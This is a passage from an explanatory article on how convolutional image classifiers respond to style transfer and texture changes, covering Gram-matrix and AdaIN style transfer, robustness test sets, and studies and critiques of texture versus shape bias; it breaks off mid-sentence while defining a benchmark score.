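# Robustness of convolutional image classifiers to changes of style and texture, and consistency training as a defence

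## How style transfer changes an image and its features

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image through successive layers of small, learned filters. Its best-known use is image classification, which means assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list. Much research on these classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Networks trained on ImageNet classify similar new photographs accurately, but they often fail when the objects in a picture stay the same and its surface appearance changes, as when a photograph is redrawn as a painting. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of comparable changes outside art, such as aerial photographs of one region that differ in season or sensor,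 and medical images whose look depends on the stain.

Style transfer methods give one image the appearance of another. Researchers use them to test classifiers and to make training data for more robust ones, so interpreting many results requires knowing exactly what these methods change.

### From pixels to class probabilities

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. At every position, each filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products, and the layer sets negative sums to zero. Each filter produces a grid of activations, which are high where the image contains the pattern the filter matches, such as an edge at a certain angle, and low elsewhere. Each of these grids is called a channel, and a layer's channels together make up its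 feature map. Filters in the next layer take all these channels as input, so they match combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids, usually by keeping the largest value in each two-by-two block.

Both style-transfer methods below use VGG-19. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, describes this network as having 16 convolutional layers, with filters three positions wide, and five pooling layers. The number of channels doubles after each of the first three pooling layers, from 64 at full resolution to 512 at one eighth of the resolution. At the top, a classifier condenses the last feature map into one score per class. The softmax function then turns these scores into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one.

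The feature statistics of a channel are the mean and standard deviation of its activations over all positions. They measure how strongly and how unevenly a pattern occurs in the image, but not where it occurs. A layer with 512 channels has 1,024 of these statistics.

### Texture, shape, colour and style

Texture is a repeated local surface pattern, such as fur or brick. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define it more formally as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that they stay the same across the region. They define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, which includes more than its silhouette. Whether something is texture or shape depends on the scale. A single bottle has a shape, but a picture full of bottles side by side counts as a texture, and the study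 uses such pictures as "bottle textures".

Style is defined even more loosely. In *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) list brush strokes, the colour map, dominant forms, composition and even the choice of subject as things that might define it, and they concede that separating style from content is not necessarily a well-defined problem. They give the example of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, whose style nobody can apply to a picture without adding structures that resemble the stars. For Mussard and colleagues, style changes affect colour palette, texture and delineation but must leave the subject recognisable. However, delineation concerns contours, which belong to shape under the definition above. In practice, researchers use "style" to mean whatever a given algorithm copies from the style image. This usually includes colour as well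 as texture, unless the user takes steps to keep the original palette.

Common corruptions, such as noise, blur, weather and compression, damage an image when a camera takes it or a computer stores it. They overlap with the other categories. Noise adds fine grain and blur removes it, so both change texture, and a shift in brightness or contrast changes colour. Corruptions differ from style changes mainly in their origin. Robustness to corruptions does not guarantee robustness to style changes, or vice versa.

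### Style transfer by optimisation

Gatys and colleagues first worked on texture alone. A description of texture has to ignore position, and they found a suitable one in the correlations between channels. Write F for the feature map of one layer, with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix G has an entry for every pair of channels i and j:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

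The sum runs over all positions k, so shuffling the positions in the same way for every channel leaves G unchanged. G still depends on which patterns occur together. Suppose two channels cover four positions and both have the values 1, 0, 1, 0, so their products add up to 2. If the second channel has the values 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the products add up to 0. Each channel has the same mean and standard deviation in both cases, so the Gram matrix contains information that these statistics lack.

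The 2016 method transfers style by combining this description with a second one for content. The algorithm passes the photograph through VGG-19 and stores its feature map at one fairly high layer, because high layers preserve the objects and their layout but lose exact pixel values, as reconstructing images from each layer showed. It then passes the painting through the same network and stores its Gram matrices at five layers, from the lowest block to the highest. A third image, which starts as white noise, goes through the network too. The algorithm compares its feature map with the photograph's (the content loss, half the sum of squared differences) and its Gram matrices with the painting's (the style loss, a weighted sum of squared differences). It then changes the third image's pixels step by step to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses, while the network's weights stay fixed.

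Usually no image fully matches both the photograph's content and the painting's style, so the weights set a compromise. With a content-to-style ratio of 1 to 10,000, the output was a textured version of the painting that showed hardly anything of the photograph. At 1 to 10, the photograph was clearly recognisable but the style matched less well. When Gatys and colleagues matched content at a low layer, the painting's texture seemed to lie on top of the photograph. When they used a higher layer, the edges and colours of the scene changed to fit the painting. Stylised images therefore keep the photograph's contours only approximately, and how well depends on the settings, which matters for studies that treat them as pictures with "the same shape". The method took up to an hour to produce an image of about 512 by 512 pixels on a graphics processor of the time.

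### Adaptive instance normalisation

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced the search over pixels with a single pass through a network. Their method, AdaIN for short, gives each channel of the content image the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the style image. For a content feature map x and a style feature map y,

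$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of a channel over all positions. The fraction strips the channel of its own level and spread, and the remaining terms impose those of the style. Huang and Belongie offer an intuition for why this works. Imagine a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes gives that channel a high average, AdaIN passes the high average on, and the spatial layout of the photograph stays in place.

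A coefficient α sets the stylisation strength. With f for the encoder (the lower layers of VGG-19), g for a decoder that turns features back into pixels, c for the content image and s for the style image, the output is

$$T(c, s, \alpha) = g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c) + \alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(c), f(s))\big)$$

Suppose the content image has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 at the four positions of one channel, and the style image has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in that channel.

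| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 4.83 | 8.66 |
| Position 2 | 3 | 6.28 | 9.55 |
| Position 3 | 5 | 7.72 | 10.45 |
| Position 4 | 7 | 9.17 | 11.34 |
| Mean | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 1.62 | 1 |

The order of the four values and the location of the peak stay the same at every strength, but the level and spread change. A later filter that responds only where this channel exceeds 6 would respond only at the last position in the content features, but at all four positions after full stylisation. It would no longer distinguish the last position from the others, even though the channel still has its highest value there. Since each channel receives its own shift, the balance between channels at a given position changes too.

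Huang and Belongie tested whether two numbers per channel, the mean and the spread, can capture style. They used a related technique, instance normalisation, which sets every channel of every image to a learned mean and spread. Style-transfer networks were known to train better with it than with batch normalisation, which computes its statistics over a whole batch of images. One possible explanation was that instance normalisation only evens out contrast, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the contrast of all training images in advance. Most of the advantage disappeared when they gave all training images roughly the same style in advance. This supports their view that instance normalisation removes style, at least the kind of style these networks copy. AdaIN does not capture which patterns occur together, so it conveys less information than Gram matrices can, though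 Huang and Belongie report similar results when they trained their decoder with a Gram-matrix loss.

The decoder was trained on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings, with a loss that rewards outputs whose features match the AdaIN target and whose channel statistics match the style. The encoder stops after three pooling layers, which reduce a 256 by 256 pixel image to a 32 by 32 grid, so the decoder must fill an eight by eight block of pixels from each position. This can blur fine contours even at α = 0, where no style is applied and the output is a reconstruction of the photograph. An experiment that wants to isolate the effect of style should therefore compare stylised images with these reconstructions rather than with the original photographs.

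A classifier computes its own feature maps from the finished picture, and the neat shift in the table won't necessarily reappear in them. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, provide indirect evidence that a large shift does carry over. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the means and covariances of the features that a different network, Inception-v3, computes for two sets of images. Their images were machine-generated imitations of CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. The distance to the real photographs was 2.52 when they stylised none of the images and 52.03 when they stylised all of them, at random strengths between 0.1 and 1. Some of that rise may come from the decoder, because the unstylised images never passed through it. Inception-v3 and VGG-19 were also both trained on ImageNet,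 so a shift is more likely to carry over between them than between less similar networks.

### The test sets

Five test sets recur in research on style robustness. The first two contain photographs altered by an algorithm, and the other three contain renditions that people drew, painted or built.

| Test set | Size | Classes | What changes | Origin of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized-ImageNet (validation part) | 50,000 images | 1,000 | Style of a random painting | Synthetic |
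| ImageNet-C | 50,000 images in 75 versions | 1,000 | Noise, blur, weather, digital effects | Synthetic, corruption rather than style |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 images | 1,000 | Sketches | Natural |
| PACS | 9,991 images | 7 | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | Natural |

Synthetic sets have the advantage that each altered picture has an original, so an experimenter can hold the content fixed and measure the change. Natural renditions, such as cartoons and toys, have no matching original, and their makers alter proportions and backgrounds as well as surfaces, so a classifier may fail on them for any of those reasons.

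Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by running every ImageNet training and validation image through AdaIN at α = 1, giving each the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434 in a Kaggle collection. The painting is unrelated to the image's class, so local texture no longer reliably indicates the class, and networks trained only on photographs do badly on these images. The researchers had used the slower optimisation method to make their cue-conflict test images, which pair the shape of one class with the texture of another. They chose AdaIN for the training images partly so that success could not depend on the quirks of a single algorithm. They also chose it for speed. Huang and Belongie measured about 14 seconds per image of 256 by 256 pixels for the optimisation method and under 0.03 seconds for AdaIN, or some 210 days against ten hours for 1.28 million images on one processor.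 Each photograph appears in only one style, so the dataset cannot be used to test how a network classifies the same photograph in different styles. Some later work, including *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), tests on an official subset with 16 broad classes, and its scores are not comparable with those on all 1,000.

ImageNet-C comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption at five severities each to the ImageNet validation images, and they ask researchers not to train on these corruptions. Since fog hides more than a change of brightness does, they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For corruption c and severity s, with E for the error rate,

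$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the 15 types, in per cent, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a deeper network and the usual baseline in this field, scored 76.7, with 57 on brightness and 89 on glass blur. The score of 76.7 means that its errors came to about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7 per cent of the images. Part of that gain reflects better accuracy on clean photographs. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, the advantage over AlexNet disappeared.

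In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) assembled ImageNet-R (R for renditions) because the original ImageNet's labellers were told to accept only photographs. The team searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami" or "tattoo". Crowd workers discarded wrong results, and graduate students checked the rest by hand. The team chose 200 classes for which renditions are plentiful and mistakes are glaring. Using all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have required annotators to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. Studies therefore compare accuracy on ImageNet-R with accuracy on photographs of the same 200 classes.

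*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which matches the ImageNet validation set in classes and size. Its sketches are separate pictures, not redrawings of the validation photographs. They lack colour and most texture, so the set is a severe test for a network that depends on either. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so gains on both sets are weaker evidence than gains on two independent sets would be.

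PACS is older and much smaller than ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and is named after its four domains, which are photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Researchers normally train on three domains and test on the fourth. A network tested on the sketches has therefore already trained on labelled paintings and cartoons, whereas a network tested on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch has usually trained on photographs, sometimes artificially altered.

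## How ordinarily trained networks respond to changed style and texture

Most image classifiers are trained only on photographs, which may be cropped, flipped or recoloured but not stylised, and they lose most of their accuracy on stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 92.9 per cent on the validation photographs and 16.4 per cent on their stylised copies in Stylized-ImageNet. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their own ResNet-50 and obtained almost the same figures, 93.3 and 17.0 per cent. Its top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest score, was 76.6 per cent on the photographs, 7.7 per cent on the stylised copies and 22.4 per cent on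 ImageNet-Sketch.

Random guessing would put the right class in the top five 0.5 per cent of the time, so the networks still extract some information about the class from the stylised images. The images contain much more of this information, since a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 79.0 per cent on it. Neither study used as its baseline images passed through the AdaIN decoder without a change of style, so the decoder itself may have caused some of the drop.

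Removing colour alone does little damage. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and four ImageNet-trained networks 160 pictures of single objects on a white background, chosen because all four networks classified them correctly. Greyscale copies caused hardly any errors. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and the gap was wider when only the edges remained. But silhouettes and edge images differ from photographs in many ways, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture.

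Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) give a more natural-looking example in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*. They rendered a three-dimensional model of a dog, then removed its surface texture but kept the shape and lighting. A standard Inception-V1 network classified the smooth dog as a piggy bank, and two channels that normally respond to dogs became less active.

### How much a small patch reveals

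Each activation in a convolutional network depends on a limited area of the image, called its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. In the last layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, it covers most or all of the image. Brendel and Bethge built modified versions, called BagNets, whose receptive fields are at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. A BagNet combines evidence from every patch but ignores how the patches are arranged, so it can use a piece of fur but not the outline of the whole animal.

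Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets and a ResNet-50 on photographs or on stylised images and reported the following top-5 accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Largest patch (pixels) | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylised images | Trained and tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Unrestricted | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 |
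| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

A patch of 9 by 9 pixels covers about one six-hundredth of a standard input image, yet patches of this size are enough for 70 per cent accuracy on photographs. Training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn how the parts of an object fit together. Restricting a network to these patches lowers its accuracy by 23 points when it is trained and tested on photographs, but by 69 points when it is trained and tested on stylised images, because stylisation replaces the local patterns that indicate the class with those of a painting.

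An unrestricted ResNet-50 may not rely on small patches, even though they suffice for ImageNet. It scores 16.4 per cent on stylised images, about four times the score of BagNet-33, which suggests that it also uses some evidence from larger areas, although it is a more accurate network in general. Local evidence also includes more than texture, since a patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye or a short stretch of contour. Geirhos and colleagues cite more direct evidence about texture from Gatys and colleagues, who found that a linear classifier given only a network's Gram matrices, which contain no positions, was almost as accurate on ImageNet as the network itself.

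### Where the sensitivity comes from

Convolutional networks can learn shape when the labels require it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with two labels, one for shape and one for texture. Some were cue-conflict images, and others were Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, so that the two tasks are equally solvable in principle. On the Navon figures, both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and in less time. Hermann and colleagues therefore looked for the cause of the networks' reliance on texture in ImageNet and the usual training routine.

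Ordinary training includes data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. The standard method for ImageNet crops a random rectangle covering between 8 and 100 per cent of the picture and rescales it to the full input size. A small crop from a picture of a dog often shows fur but no outline. Hermann and colleagues compared this method with always cropping the centre of the picture. They measured shape bias, the share of shape answers among a network's shape and texture answers on cue-conflict images. Centre crops raised shape bias in all four architectures tested, including from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent in ResNet-50 and from 11.2 to 15.8 per cent in VGG-16. Centre crops also lowered ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent.

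Changing the appearance of the training photographs had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues added these changes to a ResNet-50's training one after another, at first applying each to half the images. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it. All figures are percentages, and accuracies are top-1.

| Training on ImageNet photographs | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet | Shape bias |
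|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 19.5 |
| + colour distortion | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 | 25.8 |
| + blur | 76.8 | 29.0 | 11.1 | 30.7 |
| + noise | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 | 36.1 |
| + crops of at least 64 per cent of the picture | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 | 48.7 |
| + alterations applied to three quarters of images | 72.0 | 30.4 | 15.1 | 55.2 |
| + three times as many training passes | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 | 62.2 |

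Colour distortion alone produced two thirds of the total gain on sketches and did not reduce accuracy on photographs. The whole set of changes roughly doubled accuracy on stylised images, although the network never trained on any and still misclassified about 85 per cent of them. In the last two rows, shape bias rose by another 13.5 points while accuracy on sketches and stylised images barely moved, so a higher shape bias score does not always mean greater robustness.

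ImageNet's labels may also contribute to texture bias. The classes include many dog breeds of similar build, and a network has to attend to their coats to separate them. Hermann and colleagues therefore trained networks on objectives that use no labels, then froze the convolutional layers and trained only a new classifier on top with the usual ImageNet labels. Shape bias in ResNet-50 was 21.9 per cent after ordinary labelled training. It rose to 32.3 per cent when the network had learned to predict how far a picture had been rotated, but fell to 14.4 per cent with Exemplar, a method that trains the network to give similar features to altered copies of one picture. Labels cannot be the whole cause, since a network can rely even more on texture when it learns its features without them.

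SimCLR, another method that brings the features of altered copies together, had the highest score among the label-free ResNet-50s, at 37.0 per cent. However, SimCLR normally uses strong colour distortion and blur, and a labelled network trained with the same alterations reached 40.4 per cent. SimCLR's score is therefore probably due more to the alterations than to its label-free objective.

Architecture mattered less than the augmentation recipe in these experiments. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a version that replaced every convolution with local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content. They trained both on ImageNet with the same settings, and shape bias was similar, at 23.2 per cent with convolution and 20.2 per cent with attention.

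All these accuracies are for architectures from 2012 to 2016, trained with recipes from the late 2010s. Newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt are usually trained with heavier augmentation, and some with more data. Changing the training recipe alone can double a ResNet-50's accuracy on stylised images, so the old figures may not hold for newer networks, and crediting an improvement to their architecture requires a comparison under equal training.

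### Shape information in the intermediate layers

A network that classifies images by texture may lose shape information during processing, or it may retain that information without using it. To find out which, Hermann and colleagues froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained linear classifiers on the activations of one layer at a time. Each classifier predicted either the shape class or the texture class of a cue-conflict image from 16 classes, so chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent.

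At the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a linear classifier identified shape in 77.9 per cent of cases and texture in 65.6 per cent. At the last feature map of ResNet-50, before the network averages it over all positions, it identified shape in 66.2 per cent and texture in 80.9 per cent. The same ResNet-50, trained with centre crops, classified only 16.3 per cent of cue-conflict images by shape. The comparison is not quite even, because the linear classifier was trained on such images and the network's own classifier was not. Still, it shows that the last feature map contains a lot of usable shape information that has little influence on the network's answer. Shape became harder to decode after the averaging step in ResNet-50 and in the final layers of AlexNet, so some of this information is lost at those stages.

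Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, defined shape more narrowly, as the two-dimensional silhouette of an object regardless of its class. They first estimated how many of a layer's channels encode shape and how many encode texture. They stylised photographs with five textures and formed two kinds of pairs, one with the same photograph in two textures and one with photographs of different classes in the same texture. A channel whose activations correlate across the first kind of pair carries information that survives a change of texture. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the estimated share of channels encoding shape rose from 12.5 per cent in the first of five stages to 17.0 per cent in the last (349 of 2,048 channels), while the share encoding texture fell from 42.2 to 33.8 per cent (692 channels). They assigned the remaining channels to neither.

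The 349 shape channels may not all respond to silhouettes. BagNet-9, which cannot use a silhouette, still had 276 shape channels by this method. The method probably also counts channels that respond to short edges, which two stylised copies of a photograph have in common.

The second experiment of Islam and colleagues tests for silhouettes more directly. They froze a network and trained a small read-out of one or three convolutional layers to mark which pixels belong to an object. They trained a separate read-out to name each pixel's class. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over classes. With three layers, the read-out from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 79.8 on silhouettes, close to the 82.2 of a network trained entirely for the task. An untrained network scored 58.0. Silhouettes could be read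 out at earlier stages than classes. With a one-layer read-out, the silhouette score was 59.6 at the third stage and 70.8 at the fourth, and did not improve after that. The score for naming each pixel's class rose from 10.9 at the third stage to 33.9 at the fourth and 50.9 at the fifth.

These read-outs scored much lower on stylised photographs. Silhouette scores fell to 45.7, from 71 to 80 on ordinary photographs, depending on the depth of the read-out. Pixel-class scores fell to 8.5, from 51 to 62. Features from an untrained network scored about 6 for pixel classes on ordinary photographs, so stylisation removed almost all of the trained network's advantage on that task.

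This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who decoded shape from stylised images quite well. Marking every pixel is harder than naming one of 16 classes, but the training data also differed. Hermann and colleagues trained their classifiers on stylised images, while Islam and colleagues trained their read-outs on ordinary photographs. A likely explanation is that much of the shape information survives stylisation in a changed form, so a decoder fitted to photographs decodes it poorly. The network's own final classifier would have the same difficulty, since it is also fitted to photographs.

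### Reconstructing images from the features

*Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) reconstructs images from a network's features to find out what those features contain. Many different images produce the same features, because a classifier discards whatever its task does not require. A single reconstruction would not show this variation, so the method generates many images that all fit the same features.

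It begins with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and restore the image from it. A further network, t, takes this code together with the classifier's features z. It turns the code into a remainder v, which holds what the features leave out, and its training pushes v towards a standard normal distribution that is independent of z. The network t is invertible, meaning that it also runs backwards without losing information. To examine an image, Rombach and colleagues compute its features z, draw a random remainder and recover a complete code:

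$$\bar{z} = t^{-1}(v \mid z), \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The decoder turns this code into a picture. The features contain what stays the same across many draws of v and lack what varies.

Rombach and colleagues applied this to the layer just before the final scores of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Features from natural photographs gave recognisable images of the right class, as did features from patches of texture with no object in view. Features from stylised photographs gave unrecognisable images, but with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the images preserved the objects.

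This evidence comes from a page of sample pictures, without a measured success rate. The method is also designed to favour images that are likely under its training data. When a patch of fur yields a complete animal, the fur has determined the class, but the body may come from the generator's training. An unrecognisable reconstruction does not prove that the shape is gone either, because the generator was trained on the features of ordinary images and may decode those of stylised images incorrectly, as the read-outs of Islam and colleagues probably did.

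### Texture in networks and in human perception

Two studies from 2026 examine whether networks organise textures as people do. A network could do this without classifying objects by texture, or the reverse.

De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, examined 12 convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, from AlexNet to ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201. They used 5,640 pictures of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "scaly". For each network, they computed Gram matrices at five layers, grouped the pictures into 47 clusters by the similarity of these matrices, and measured how much a picture's cluster reveals about its class. The best clusters provided about 2.7 of the roughly 5.5 bits needed to identify one of 47 equally common classes. In most networks,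 the deepest of the five layers did best.

The same study found no significant correlation between these results and Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. With 12 networks, however, only a strong correlation would have been detectable. The low information score partly reflects the limits of Gram matrices and the clustering method, since the networks may hold texture information that neither captures. The result still matters for style transfer, because an algorithm that matches Gram matrices copies a description of texture that agrees only partly with human categories.

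In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) compared one convolutional network, VGG-19, with three vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. The researchers made three synthetic imitations of each natural texture, ranging from crude black-and-white patterns to close copies that match the original's Gram matrices in VGG-19. They then asked 51 people to pick the odd one out of three textures shown for a fifth of a second. If a network is human-like, its representations of two kinds of texture should be more similar the more often people confused them.

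De Paolis and colleagues measured how well an image's nearest neighbours among one kind of texture predict its neighbours among another in each network. This measure correlated with human performance at 0.94 to 0.96 for the transformers and at 0.66 for VGG-19, though the VGG-19 correlation was not statistically significant. They suggest that architecture may be the main reason for the difference. The evidence for this is weak, because four kinds of texture make only six pairs. Each correlation therefore rests on six points, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

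The networks also differ in how they were trained. VGG-19 learned to classify labelled images. Among the transformers, CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, DINO-v2 learned features without labels and iGPT learned to predict the next part of an image. The study lists ImageNet as the training data for all four, which is doubtful for CLIP and DINO-v2, whose developers are known for using much larger web collections. The researchers averaged the transformers' features over all image patches but mention no such averaging for VGG-19. If VGG-19's features kept their positions, the comparison put it at a disadvantage, because a synthetic texture repeats the original's patterns in different places.

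## Whether convolutional networks rely on texture or on shape

The claim that convolutional networks "rely on texture" can mean that a network follows texture when texture and shape conflict, that it needs texture to recognise ordinary photographs, or that its accuracy falls when the style of an image changes. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a network might follow texture in every conflict and still recognise most photographs after a filter has smoothed their texture away, because shape is then the main evidence left. Much of the disagreement in this field arises because researchers tested one of these claims and drew conclusions about another.

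### The cue-conflict experiment

To test shape against texture, Geirhos and colleagues combined the 160 object pictures from their greyscale and silhouette tests with 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, which the same four networks also classified correctly. Both sets covered 16 everyday classes, including cat, car, clock and oven. They then used optimisation-based style transfer to give each object a texture from the other set, producing images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape class and a texture class, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these images, shape and texture belong to the same class, so the analysis uses the other 1,200.

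Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers asked them which object category they saw, without mentioning shape or texture. The four networks gave their usual scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which the researchers mapped to the same 16 categories.

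The shape bias score summarises the answers:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of answers that name the shape class and the texture class. Answers that name neither are excluded. People named the shape class in 95.9 per cent of the counted answers, AlexNet in 42.9, GoogLeNet in 31.2, ResNet-50 in 22.1 and VGG-16 in 17.2. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 64 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant, and no kind of cat was among its three highest scores. A larger ResNet trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a similar bias towards texture, so the effect is not specific to ImageNet.

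In control experiments, also by Geirhos and colleagues, ten people told to name the shape answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions. Another ten, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. In a further experiment, the researchers cut object shapes out of texture pictures and placed them on a white background. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with style transfer.

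### What the shape bias score leaves out

Shape bias does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary networks. One names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent, so its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80 per cent. The other names the shape in 80 per cent of images and the texture in 20 per cent. Its shape bias is also 80 per cent, although it always recognises one of the two cues and the first network recognises neither in nine images out of ten. A network's shape bias can also rise merely because it becomes worse at recognising texture.

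Many answers name neither the shape class nor the texture class. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Kim and colleagues add that the usual scoring hides part of the problem, because it considers only the experiment's 16 classes. If a network scores rabbit highest and cat second, but rabbit is not among the 16, the scoring records "cat". Over a range of convolutional networks, this restriction raised average accuracy on cue-conflict images from 4 to 20 per cent for shape and from 21 to 30 per cent for texture.

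Restricting the labels affects shape bias differently in different networks. ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 22 per cent with restricted labels and a little under 20 per cent with all 1,000 classes, so the restriction does not explain its preference for texture. Inception-V3 has a shape bias of 50 per cent with restricted labels and 56 per cent with all 1,000 classes, which makes it slightly shape-biased when the labels are unrestricted.

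### Whether the images contain a fair conflict

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the way the experiment presents the two cues. Style transfer copies the texture picture's colours and pieces of its contours along with its texture, so a "clock texture" may contain recognisable parts of clocks. The texture also covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it, so a network that adds up evidence over all positions receives more evidence for the texture class. The objection about the background is consistent with the result of the control with filled outlines, in which the texture stayed inside the object and the networks' texture bias was weaker.

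Their remaining objection is that the human participants chose among icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to match shapes, particularly when they were unsure.

Kim and colleagues tested whether shape and texture are separate in cue-conflict images. For each class, they compared networks' accuracy on the shapes in these images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the cue-conflict shapes correlated mainly with accuracy on edges and hardly at all with accuracy on silhouettes, so the images are a poor test of overall form. Accuracy on the transferred textures also correlated somewhat with accuracy on shape-only pictures, as one would expect if pieces of contour are transferred along with the texture. In some images, one cue almost hides the other; a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, for example, is hardly recognisable as a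 keyboard.

They also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. These people named the shape correctly in 78 per cent of cases and the texture in only 42 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Some participants had kept naming shapes when asked for textures, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find it very hard to ignore shape. The results for texture suggest that those participants may also have been unable to tell what the texture was.

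People and networks classified the same images, so the difference between them still shows that most of these networks respond to the transferred pattern where people respond to the contours. But if the cues are unequal, a score of 22 per cent does not mean that a network bases 22 per cent of its recognition on shape.

### A benchmark with one cue in each picture

REFINED-BIAS, the replacement that Kim and colleagues propose, uses separate pictures for shape and texture instead of mixed images. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. Ten are classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. To make a shape picture, the researchers separate the object from its background, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches from the object's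 interior and rearrange them. In a study, 66 participants classified 99 per cent of the shape pictures and 87 per cent of the texture pictures correctly, with kappa values of 0.98 and 0.80.

The benchmark scores networks over all 1,000 ImageNet classes and gives partial credit for near misses. If the correct class has rank r_i in a network's scores for picture i, its sensitivity to a cue over N pictures is

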